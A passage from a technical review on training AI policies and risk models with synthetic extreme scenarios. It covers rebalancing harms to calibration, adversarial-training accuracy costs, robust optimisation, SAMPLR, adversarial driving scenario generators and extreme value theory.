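They also measured the loss in performance in a car-racing simulator with invisible patches of ice on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. On average, about 6% of the track was icy. One group of policies trained on tracks chosen for high estimated regret. Another used the same kind of selection, but with the ice always drawn at its real frequency. On new tracks with the real frequency of ice, the first group scored 543 on average and the second 618. The first group had practised on too little ice, because ice-free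 tracks offered more reward and therefore more regret, so the selection favoured them. The result supports the claim that wrong frequencies hurt ordinary performance, and it shows that an automatic curriculum can introduce them without anyone choosing to. Because the ice was undersampled, the result is not evidence that oversampling a hazard makes policies too cautious.

### Risk models trained on too many rare cases

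The clearest measurements of frequency error come from medicine, where researchers can compare predicted risks with patients' actual outcomes. When an outcome is rare, developers of risk models often rebalance the training data until half the cases have it. They can delete ordinary cases (undersampling), copy the rare ones (oversampling) or use SMOTE, which creates new cases by interpolating between similar real ones. SMOTE is the closest of these to a scenario generator, though the cases it creates never go beyond the range of recorded patients.

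van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three on logistic regression, a standard statistical model for estimating the probability of an outcome. They simulated 24 settings with different sample sizes, numbers of predictors and outcome rates, ran each 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 fresh cases. They looked mainly at calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk really have the outcome. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, which is how far the predicted log-odds would have to move to be right on average. Zero is ideal and a negative number means the risks are too high.

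Rebalancing to equal numbers should multiply the odds by 99 when the real rate is 1%, by 9 when it is 10% and by 2.3 when it is 30%. The logarithms of those factors are close to what the researchers measured:

| Real rate of the outcome | Intercept expected from rebalancing alone | Median intercept measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

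Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. With an intercept of −4.5, a patient whose true risk is 1% receives an estimate of about 48%.

Rebalancing did not systematically improve the models' ability to rank patients who had the outcome above those who didn't. Rebalanced models detected more of the rare cases at the usual cut-off of 50%, but lowering the cut-off on an ordinary model had a similar effect. In a case study of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant, the ordinary model detected about 30% of malignant tumours at the 50% cut-off. Either rebalancing or lowering the cut-off raised this to between 69% and 75%. But only the rebalanced models overestimated the risk so badly that, at some thresholds a doctor might use, treating nobody would have been better than following them.

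Later work tested whether this happened only with logistic regression or simulated patients. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested four kinds of rebalancing and a control with each of six learning algorithms. In simulations, the rebalanced models generally overestimated risk. One exception was the random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on copied cases, which often stayed well calibrated, but it too overestimated risk on real intensive-care records. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained a range of models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing left the models' ranking of patients by risk about the same or slightly worse. It raised the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, by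 a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people in the dataset, copying cases raised one model's score from 0.027 to 0.162. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and they suggest that a gentler ratio such as one to four might distort the probabilities less.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found less harm from SMOTE than the clinical studies did. Across five public datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. The gap grew steadily as Liu added more synthetic cases, but each increase was small. The contrast with the clinical studies is partly due to the data. Four of the five datasets had only two or three ordinary cases for each rare one, so balancing them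 barely changed the odds. On the fifth, with a ratio of 70 to 1, SMOTE still did little harm, while undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes that increase to the small training set that undersampling left, about 50 cases, because a control model trained on equally few cases did just as badly. But Liu balanced the control sample too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small sample from that of the false frequency of rare cases.

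### Why the repair may not carry over

A frequency error on its own is easy to undo if someone knows the real frequency. van den Goorbergh and colleagues added a single constant to each rebalanced model's log-odds, fitted on the original data, and the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. In 2024 Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, proposed a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. For a rare outcome with true rate p and training rate q, the standard adjustment is

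true odds = model's odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

In the ice example, a model trained at 30% ice gives a 4.3% chance of ice when the light is off. With p at 1%, the formula corrects this to 0.1%, so the car can drive at full speed again.

Recalibration can correct part of this distortion. In the recent clinical study *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a model for predicting coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease initially predicted about eighteen times as many cases as occurred, because its developers had oversampled aneurysm cases. Adjusting the intercept brought predicted and observed totals into line and cut the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022, but the model still overestimated risk for the patients it rated at highest risk. Carriero and colleagues likewise found that recalibration corrected the average but left some models' estimates too extreme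 or too moderate.

Some developers don't make the adjustment. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, cites a published suicide model whose developers weighted each person who died 124 times as heavily as each person who didn't. The reviewers point to the model's calibration curves as evidence of the damage.

The repair is the best reply to the sceptics on frequency, but its requirements are hard to meet for unprecedented events. The formula needs p, and sixty years without the event are compatible with values of p that differ by factors of thousands. Fitting the constant from data instead requires real examples of the event, and there are none.

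The training data must also be free of other errors. Liu found that the formula worked for undersampling but failed for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. If interpolating between real patients distorts the rare cases enough to make the formula fail, inventing a storm or a crash from scratch may well do the same.

Finally, this correction works only if the model outputs a probability. A risk model does, so a doctor can adjust the probability before acting on it. Many driving policies output a steering angle and a brake pressure instead. If 30% of training scenarios have ice but the real rate is 1%, training inflates the odds of ice by a factor of about 42. Dividing by 42 would correct an estimate of those odds, but if the policy has learned to drive slowly everywhere, its output contains no such estimate. Engineers would have to build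 the system to estimate the danger separately from choosing the action, or correct the frequencies during training.

### What adversarial training costs on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training deliberately exposes a model to harder inputs than it will normally meet, and researchers have long documented its drawbacks in image classification. An adversary slightly alters the pixels of a picture, choosing the change most likely to cause a wrong label, and the classifier trains on the altered pictures. Researchers usually report accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack, but they seldom report how the same kind of network would have scored on ordinary pictures without adversarial training.

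*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplied the missing comparison between 186 adversarially trained models and normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in ten and a hundred categories, and the much larger ImageNet. The table gives the adversarially trained models' average accuracy under attack and the average change in their ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the normally trained networks.

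| Dataset and limit on the attack | Accuracy under attack | Change in ordinary accuracy | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each pixel | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, limit on each pixel | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Only two of the adversarially trained models beat their normally trained counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. However, Bunzel took the baseline accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the networks under matching conditions, and about half the baselines are for a similar design, not the same one. Differences in training recipe therefore widen or narrow the measured gap. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, and the newer ones lose less accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of ordinary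 pictures correctly and 75.3% of attacked ones.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the main explanations for why robustness reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the two goals conflict inherently for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help to identify ordinary pictures but become unreliable under tiny changes. Such a feature resembles full speed in the ice example, because it works well on most pictures and fails badly on a few. A classifier that stops using it resists attacks better but is less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes another widely accepted cause: adversarial training produces more complicated boundaries between categories, and these generalise less well to new pictures.

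Researchers disagree about whether this loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work questioning whether it is, and aims to improve ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack at once. The proportion of altered pictures also matters, as frequency did in the icy road example. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied the weight on unaltered pictures during training. On CIFAR-10, doubling that weight raised a smaller network's ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy under the strongest attack from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, ordinary accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.6%, but accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. An intermediate mix gave the best overall results.

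These experiments give reason for caution in driving and robotics, but they don't show how much performance in ordinary conditions would suffer there. An attack on a picture is a tiny change designed to fool a classifier, while a flood or a skid is a large physical change that may call for a different action. Pinto and colleagues' simulated walker even did slightly better in undisturbed conditions after training against an opponent.

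### Pessimism when the probabilities are uncertain

Distributionally robust optimisation can also be too cautious. It prepares for a set of probability distributions, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the ambiguity set in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. How cautious the result is depends on the size of that set. If the set includes every possible distribution over a list of cases, the method becomes plain worst-case planning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) calls this "overly conservative" because it ignores all available statistics.

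*From Data to Decisions* (2017) describes the trade-off mathematically. A wider radius around the data makes the real cost less likely to exceed the predicted cost, but also makes the predictions "pessimistically biased". The paper proves that, in its setting, the method achieves the best possible balance between the two. This result is a strong defence of the method where data exist, but the user still has to choose the radius.

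Suppose a designer in the icy-road example knows only that between 0% and 30% of trips are icy. The worst case for any sensible policy is 30%. At that rate, slowing only on a warning earns 5.55 per trip and always slowing earns 6.40, so the designer chooses always slowing and can promise at least 6.40. If ice is then present on 1% of trips, the car earns 6.98.

The car earned 2.73 less per trip than it could have, though defenders can fairly point out that it did better than promised. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this as an advantage, saying that robust decisions "under-promise and over-deliver" while ordinary ones do the reverse. But a policy can do better than a low promise and still cause a large and permanent loss, which the user never sees because nobody runs the better policy for comparison.

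Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on the stakes, as it did for Pourahmadi and colleagues' power schedules. For an unprecedented event, the designer has little evidence for narrowing the ambiguity set, so the range of conditions to prepare for tends to be wide and the premium high. Advocates can rightly reply that a wide range is an honest description of what people know, but a utility still needs some other way to decide how much of its customers' money to spend preparing for it.

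### Artificial changes and natural ones

Even a designer who accepts worse ordinary performance needs the training to help when a real extreme event occurs. An early test of this kind of benefit, in image recognition, was discouraging. Researchers had built many benchmarks by altering existing photographs at the pixel level, and had found ways to make classifiers cope with the alterations. They hoped these classifiers would also cope with natural shifts, which are differences that arise without anyone editing the pictures.

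*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared robustness to artificial changes with robustness to natural shifts in a large collection of trained classifiers. It adjusted for each model's accuracy on unshifted pictures, because a generally better classifier is likely to score higher on shifted pictures too, even if nothing has made it more robust. After this adjustment, robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly, if at all. Methods designed to increase robustness often did nothing for the natural shifts, although a few helped. Only training on a more diverse dataset improved results on several natural shifts.

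The models in that comparison are several generations old, and none of the natural shifts was a disaster. Still, the comparison shows that success on invented scenarios does not guarantee success in real ones. A classifier can learn to withstand the alterations its trainers thought of, such as added noise, without learning anything about how the world changes on its own.

A simulator varies only what its designers thought to vary, so the benefit of diverse data is weaker support for domain randomisation than its advocates may think. If the designers randomise the colour of the road and the position of the sun, the policy sees plenty of variety but gets no practice at handling a flooded road.

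## The third view: extreme scenarios tied to reality

Supporters of the third view correct for unrealistic scenario frequencies during training, because many driving policies output no probability that engineers could adjust afterwards. They want a car to practise on ice more often than it would on real roads, but still learn the decisions that are best given how often ice actually occurs. Jiang and colleagues call this grounding.

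### Importance weighting

The simplest correction is importance weighting, the reweighting of training examples described earlier. In the icy-road example, 30% of training trips and 1% of real trips have ice, so the weights are

- icy trip: 0.01 / 0.30 = 1/30
- clear trip: 0.99 / 0.70 ≈ 1.41

In 6,950 of the 10,000 training trips, the warning light was off. The 300 icy trips among them are now weighted to count as 10, and the 6,650 clear ones as 9,405, so the estimated chance of ice when the light is off falls from 4.3% to the true 0.1%. The policy then learns to slow down only when the light is on, and its average reward on real roads rises from 6.98 to 9.71.

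The correction works well here because neither weight is large. The effective sample size measures how much noise the weights add. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 7,140, so 10,000 weighted trips are roughly as informative as 7,140 trips sampled at the real rate.

Weights become large when something common in reality is scarce in training. Suppose each trip has twenty stretches of road, and each stretch independently has a 30% chance of ice in training and a 1% chance in reality. About 82% of real trips then have no ice, compared with about one training trip in 1,250. Each ice-free training trip needs a weight of about 1,025 (0.99/0.70 to the power of 20), and a set of 10,000 trips contains only about eight of them. If the car does badly on two of those eight by chance, the weights make this look like a serious fault in everyday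 driving. The effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 12. Engineers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but the correction is then incomplete.

Weighting also cancels the emphasis that oversampling was meant to give. When each icy trip counts for a thirtieth, mistakes on ice affect the total as little as they would on real roads. The extra trips still give a more accurate estimate of what happens on ice, but training gives no more priority to handling ice well.

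Choosing the right weights requires at least a rough estimate of the real rate. If an engineer knows only that ice affects between 1 trip in 200 and 1 in 20,000, the weight for an icy trip could be anything from 1/60 to 1/6,000. With the larger weight, the policy learns to slow down on a warning, and with the smaller one it learns to ignore the warning. In this example, any assumed rate between 0.18% and 23% leads to the same policy, so a rough estimate is enough if the whole plausible range lies within those limits.

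### When a skewed curriculum does harm

As the previous section noted, a skewed training set needs no correction if the car can tell which condition it is in. Jiang and colleagues show why by writing out the value of a policy π after the history τ, meaning everything it has observed and done so far:

V(π | τ) ∝ Σ over θ: P(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

Here θ is a condition such as ice or no ice. P(θ) is how often the condition occurs, and it is the only factor that a skewed curriculum changes. If only one condition could have produced the history, P(τ | θ) is zero for all the others and only one term of the sum remains. P(θ) then multiplies the value of every policy by the same number, so the best policy stays the best. If several conditions could have produced the history, several terms remain and P(θ) determines how much each one matters.

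Trainers can therefore train a car on as many visibly flooded roads as they like without distorting its behaviour on dry ones. They can't do the same with black ice, because the car has to choose a speed before it can detect whether there is any.

Jiang and colleagues built a small game to isolate this effect. An agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and in the last room eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each game, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives a reward of 10 when it is correct. The average reward is 2.1 for always eating the apple and 3.0 for always eating the banana. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 77% of the time, so a fairly small change in frequency changes which fruit the agent should eat.

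One group of agents trained on games with high estimated regret. This curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on randomly drawn games saw the right frequencies but struggled to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. The most successful agents trained under a curriculum that controlled the number of rooms but chose the correct fruit at the real rates, with one fruit correct 70% of the time.

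That solution suits the game because the fruit affects only the final reward. But ice on a road changes what happens after the car reaches it. If the simulator always draws ice at its real rate, the car gets little practice at recovering from a skid.

### SAMPLR

Jiang and colleagues designed SAMPLR to give the car that practice without a false impression of how common ice is. They tested it in the car-racing simulator with invisible ice described earlier. It works as follows:

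1. The curriculum picks a track with high estimated regret from a stored collection, and the policy starts driving on it. (In about half of all episodes, the system only scores a new track for the collection and does no training.)
2. At each moment, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion.
3. The second simulator redraws the ice on the sections the car has not reached, using the real frequency of ice and the amount the car has met so far.
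4. The policy chooses an action, and the second simulator calculates the reward and what happens next.
5. The policy learns from that result, and the system uses it to estimate regret as well.
6. The second simulator copies the car from the main simulator again, and the drive continues on the track the curriculum picked.

The third step depends on a short calculation. The amount of ice varies from track to track. After a car has crossed a number of icy and clear sections, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is

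(1 + icy sections) / (16 + all sections crossed)

A car that has crossed twenty sections without meeting ice should expect about a 2.8% chance of ice on the next one. If eight of the twenty were icy, it should expect a 25% chance. The policy can therefore correctly learn to drive more carefully after several skids without learning to expect ice from the start.

In symbols, the policy maximises

E over τ from D: U(π | τ)

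where D is the skewed set of histories that arise in training, and U(π | τ) is the expected reward from that point on at real frequencies. The curriculum controls which situations the policy practises, and the real frequencies determine what counts as a good decision in each of them. Every step counts equally, so no trip needs a weight of a thousand. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier method, OFFER, that used importance weights in reinforcement learning, but it aimed at average performance in one setting instead of robustness across many. They did not test weighting against SAMPLR.

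They also prove that if training finds a policy within a small amount ε of the best on the highest-regret scenarios, the policy is within ε of the best in every scenario that can really occur. Training at real frequencies guarantees only that the average is within ε. If 1% of trips are icy, a policy could fall short by 100ε on each icy trip and still meet the average. But "best" means best given the information available to the car. If there is no sign of ice and ice is rare, the best decision may still be to drive fast, and the guarantee does not prevent a resulting crash.

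The table shows the average return over ten training runs, on Formula 1 tracks that are longer and more complex than the training tracks. Plain randomisation draws tracks at random, with ice at its real frequency. The next two columns use the high-regret curriculum, first with no correction and then with ice always drawn at its real frequency.

| Ice on the test track | Plain randomisation | Uncorrected curriculum | Ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
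|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At realistic levels of ice, SAMPLR did as well as the curriculum with real ice frequencies, so its extra practice on ice did not measurably hurt its performance in ordinary conditions. It did better on much icier tracks, and Jiang and colleagues report that the advantage was statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. These tracks are extreme relative to the training distribution, so this is good evidence for the third view. Still, SAMPLR's return at 40% ice was less than a third of its return in ordinary conditions, and at 60% it was about zero.

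The experiment doesn't show how well SAMPLR prevents excessive caution. Training on too much ice would cause that caution, but the uncorrected curriculum included too little. Policies trained with SAMPLR encountered more ice than those trained with the other methods and still drove fast. However, no policies were trained on that much ice without the correction, so we don't know how slowly they would have driven.

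The researchers also tested SAMPLR under ideal conditions. They supplied the exact distribution of ice, the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first, and the program had a record of which crossed sections had been icy, even though the car couldn't detect ice. They suggest estimating the real frequency from samples when it is unknown, but an event that has never happened provides no samples, and neither SAMPLR nor importance weighting can supply the missing frequency.

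### Attacks that resemble real traffic

Researchers in autonomous driving have put more work into making dangerous scenarios believable than into correcting how often they appear. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* points out that a generator that searches only for collisions can produce vehicles that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to hit the car being trained. Training against such vehicles may teach the car to avoid maneuvers that never happen.

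Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, combine the search for collisions with a model of realistic traffic. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training, which means that the attacks change as the policy learns. It scores each path y that another vehicle might take by

P(y | traffic so far) × Σ over recent drives d: P(d) × C(y, d)

The first factor comes from a forecasting model that learned from recorded traffic how vehicles tend to move. The sum estimates how likely a collision is, based on the learning car's recent drives through the same scene. C is 0 if the two vehicles never touch and 0.99^k if they first touch at time step k, so earlier collisions score higher.

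The procedure starts with one second of a real traffic recording. The forecasting model proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle over the next eight seconds, and CAT scores each one against the car's last five drives. The car then practises against the highest-scoring path, and the new drive replaces the oldest of the five. This takes about 3 seconds per scene, compared with about two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier generator, so CAT can keep producing new attacks throughout training.

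Multiplying the two factors keeps the attacks from becoming too strange. Suppose one path has a forecast probability of 20% and would hit the car in one of its five recent drives, while another has a probability of 3% and would hit it in all five. If the drives are equally likely and the collisions happen equally early, the scores are about 0.04 and 0.03, so CAT picks the more ordinary path. But CAT picks the highest-scoring path every time, so although the traffic model limits how odd an attack can be, attacks are still more common in training than on real roads.

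Zhang and colleagues trained four groups of driving policies on 400 recorded scenes and tested them on 100 others. The first group trained on the unmodified recordings. The second faced attacks built by fixed rules, and the third faced attacks generated once, before training, against the car's recorded path. The fourth used CAT. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covers.

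| Training | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 72.9% | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| Attacks generated before training | 68.9% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 72.5% | 13.4% | 28.2% |

Policies trained on rule-based attacks crashed less in ordinary traffic but, as sceptics predict, they also covered about ten percentage points less of the route. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. With CAT, the crash rate fell by about a third and route completion hardly changed. Training on synthetic dangerous scenarios therefore doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse, and the kind of danger seems to matter a great deal. A crash in about one of every seven ordinary scenes is still far too many for a real car, so these policies are useful for comparing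 training methods but don't represent a finished product.

### Adjustable severity

Later researchers tested CAT and found more caution than Zhang and colleagues had. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* introduced a generator called SAGE and compared policies trained with it to policies trained with other methods. On attacks made by SAGE, policies trained with CAT drove 22% slower than policies trained on replayed recordings, and those trained on rule-based attacks drove 32% slower. Policies trained with SAGE drove slightly faster than the replay-trained policies but crashed in only 31% of scenes, compared with 44% for the replay-trained policies and 37% for those trained with CAT. These results suggest that slowing down under attack isn't always necessary, though it is sometimes the right response.

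SAGE treats impossible behaviour differently from unusual behaviour. It ranks any path on which the attacking vehicle would leave the road or hit a stationary vehicle below every path that avoids both. Among the feasible paths, it weighs danger against realism, with penalties for violent acceleration, very sharp turns and spinning at low speed. If everything were added into a single score, a path could make up for leaving the road by being dangerous enough. When the researchers removed the map constraint, the generator learned to take shortcuts across ground where no vehicle could drive.

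The user can also choose how dangerous the scenarios are. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same forecasting model, one with 90% of the weight on danger and 10% on realism, and the other with those weights reversed. They then blended the numbers inside the two models:

blended model = (1 − λ) × realistic model + λ × dangerous model

Raising λ from 0 to 1 turns a vehicle that keeps to its lane into one that cuts in or brakes suddenly, without further training the generator. During policy training, the researchers gradually made the attacks more severe and more frequent.

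At its most aggressive setting, SAGE caused collisions in 76% of scenes when the other car simply repeated its recorded path, compared with 95% for CAT. Against a trained policy that could react, the rates were 28% for SAGE and 30% for CAT. SAGE's attacks had much lower penalties for unrealistic behaviour, but the researchers had trained it to reduce those penalties. SAGE's speeds and accelerations were further from those in the recorded traffic than CAT's were, although its turning was closer. The researchers interpret the larger differences as evidence that SAGE finds rare but coherent manoeuvres, but unrealistic manoeuvres could also produce them.

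By the middle of training, the probability of an attack in each episode had risen from 10% to 90%, far above any plausible rate on real roads, and nothing corrected for it. Even so, the researchers report that the SAGE-trained policy did best overall in ordinary replayed traffic. Jiang and colleagues' analysis offers a likely explanation. A car cutting in is usually visible before it hits anything, so the policy can react to what it sees without assuming that every driver is hostile. The same training schedule might do much more harm if the danger gave no warning.

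### Scenarios with a way out

A believable attack can still be impossible to escape. A driver in the next lane could realistically swerve into the car, leaving no time to react. The policy cannot learn from such a scenario which action is better, just as it cannot from the walled-off mazes described earlier. *From Attacks to Curricula*, a June 2026 preprint by a team that overlaps with SAGE's, traces the excessive caution of some adversarially trained policies to such scenarios.

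The researchers filter scenarios with a rule-based expert driver that knows exactly where every other vehicle will be in the next few moments. They run the expert through each candidate scenario and call it solvable if the expert avoids a crash and covers at least 85% of the route. They then fine-tune the attack generator to produce solvable paths more often. If all 32 candidates for a scene are unsolvable, they train the generator to favor those in which the expert gets noticeably further before crashing.

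The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20. The average shortest time to collision in a scenario stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the filter did not simply replace dangerous scenarios with easy ones. But the share of solvable scenarios rose only from 96.05% to 99.87%, because most candidates were already solvable. Unsolvable scenarios may be more common in actual training, since the generator selects the candidates most likely to cause a collision.

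The expert's abilities also make "solvable" an imperfect label. The expert has information about the future, so it can start braking before any sensor could detect the danger, and the filter may accept scenarios that no real car could survive. The filter could also reject scenarios that a good driver would escape by swerving into an empty lane, because the expert follows its lane and responds to threats only by braking or accelerating.

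The researchers tested the filter separately from their second idea, which was to choose scenarios according to what the policy currently finds difficult. For this they trained a model to predict whether the policy would succeed in each scenario, based partly on how it acts in 149 standard situations. A scenario's chance of selection is proportional to

1 − predicted probability of success

This rule needs the filter because a scenario that nobody can survive has a success probability of zero, and the rule would otherwise select such scenarios most often. The regret-based methods described earlier avoid this problem because an impossible scenario has zero regret.

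| Training | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| CAT with solvable scenarios | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable scenarios chosen by predicted difficulty | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% |

The filter alone lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 1.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs (1.3 points for CAT and 2.6 for the filtered version). Its effect under attack was larger, at 2.5 points. Choosing scenarios by predicted difficulty lowered the ordinary crash rate by a further 3 points, and the full method needed about 40% fewer training steps than CAT to bring that rate below 16%. The evidence is therefore stronger for adapting scenarios to the learner than for the filter, although selecting by difficulty needs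 some kind of filter to work properly. CAT also raised route completion slightly in this study, which supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that it does not make ordinary driving worse.

Filtering out unavoidable crashes leaves a policy less prepared for real emergencies. When a crash is unavoidable, a good driver tries to make the impact less severe, and a policy never trained on such crashes has little chance to learn this. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, engineers would have to restore those scenarios and also make the penalty depend on the severity of the impact, because the reward subtracts the same amount for every collision.

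All of these driving results come from simulation. The experiments on CAT, SAGE and solvable scenarios ran in the same simulator, MetaDrive, on nine-second scenes from the same collection of recordings, with 70 to 100 scenes for testing. The later studies also reused CAT's forecasting model and many of its settings, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

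The attacks are also familiar kinds of danger, such as sudden braking, cutting in and turning across traffic. CAT chooses among possible movements predicted by a model trained on recorded traffic. This keeps the scenarios believable but close to the record, so such a generator cannot produce a flooded road or a collapsing bridge. Tying scenarios to recorded behaviour can therefore exclude unprecedented events that engineers want to prepare for.

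### Keeping invented extremes for testing

Engineers who doubt that an invented disaster is realistic, or that its assumed frequency is right, can leave it out of training and use it only as a test, where they can discard a misleading result. They also don't need to know how likely the disaster is to learn from the test. If a car crashes on simulated ice at full speed, they learn something about the car whether ice occurs on 1% of trips or 0.001%. They can then respond without retraining, for example by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather.

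The drawback of keeping attacks only for testing is that the policy never learns from them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a developer who did this would have been left with the replay-trained policy, which crashed in 19.9% of ordinary scenes, compared with 13.4% for the policy trained on attacks. A compromise is to train on moderate scenarios and test on more extreme ones. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* similarly argues that training needs challenging but realistic behaviour, while stress tests may need much more severe behaviour. For stress tests, its method, SAGE, can go beyond its most dangerous setting by extending the change that turned the original forecasting model into the dangerous one. The resulting scenarios are harsher than either of its two models would normally produce, and less certain to be realistic.

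The test scenarios should come from a different generator, because policies tend to do best on the kind of attack they trained on, as noted earlier. The SAGE researchers tested each group of policies against attacks from three generators, with these crash rates:

| Training | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
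| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Replayed recordings | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

Some of the gaps are small, and the one between CAT and SAGE policies on CAT attacks is well within the variation between runs. Every form of attack training beat replay on every test, so some of what the policies learned carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

But the measured benefit depends on the test. Compared with replay, CAT training lowered the crash rate by 15.6 percentage points on CAT's own attacks and by 7.2 points on rule-based attacks. A developer who trained and tested with CAT would have reported more than twice the improvement found in the rule-based test, even if all the test roads were new to the car.

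An independent test needs a generator with a different underlying model and preferably different data. CAT and SAGE use the same forecasting model, so both are likely to miss any manoeuvre to which that model assigns almost no probability. The rule-based generator instead bends another vehicle's route towards points on the car's future path. Engineers also have to keep the test generator's scenarios out of later rounds of training, because a policy retrained on its failures will score better on that generator's attacks whether or not it has become safer on real roads.

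## Can a generator produce credible events more extreme than its data?

Weather is the best field for testing whether a generator can produce credible events more extreme than its data. Scientists know the laws that govern air and water, and detailed global records cover several decades. Researchers can leave the worst recorded storms out of a model's training data and check whether it generates similar ones. Market generators and the neural networks that simulate driving have no comparable test.

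Most of the learned systems in these tests are forecasting models. They predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one but don't make decisions, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. Their results can show whether and how often a learned model produces realistic versions of events absent from its training data, but not whether a policy trained on those events will act better in a real emergency.

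### Extending the curve

The oldest way past the record is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the largest observations and extends it. It rests on a theorem that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u follow approximately one family of curves:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so the probability of very large values falls slowly. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/ξ.

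If the quantity passes the threshold λ times a year on average, the level it passes once in m years (the return level) is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(λm)^ξ − 1]

Suppose daily rainfall in a town exceeds 50 mm twice a year on average, and the fit gives σ = 12 mm and ξ = 0.1. The 100-year level is 50 + 120 × (200^0.1 − 1), or about 134 mm. The 1,000-year level is about 187 mm, roughly 50% higher than the 124 mm the town should expect to exceed once in sixty years.

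That answer is very sensitive to ξ. The table keeps σ fixed and changes only the shape:

| ξ | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 99 mm | 114 mm |
| 0 | 114 mm | 141 mm |
| 0.1 | 134 mm | 187 mm |
| 0.2 | 163 mm | 264 mm |

Sixty years of data would give about 120 days above the threshold. The standard error of ξ is then roughly (1 + ξ)/√120, or 0.1, which is barely small enough to distinguish the second row from the fourth. An engineer sizing drains for a 1,000-year storm could defend either 141 mm or 264 mm.

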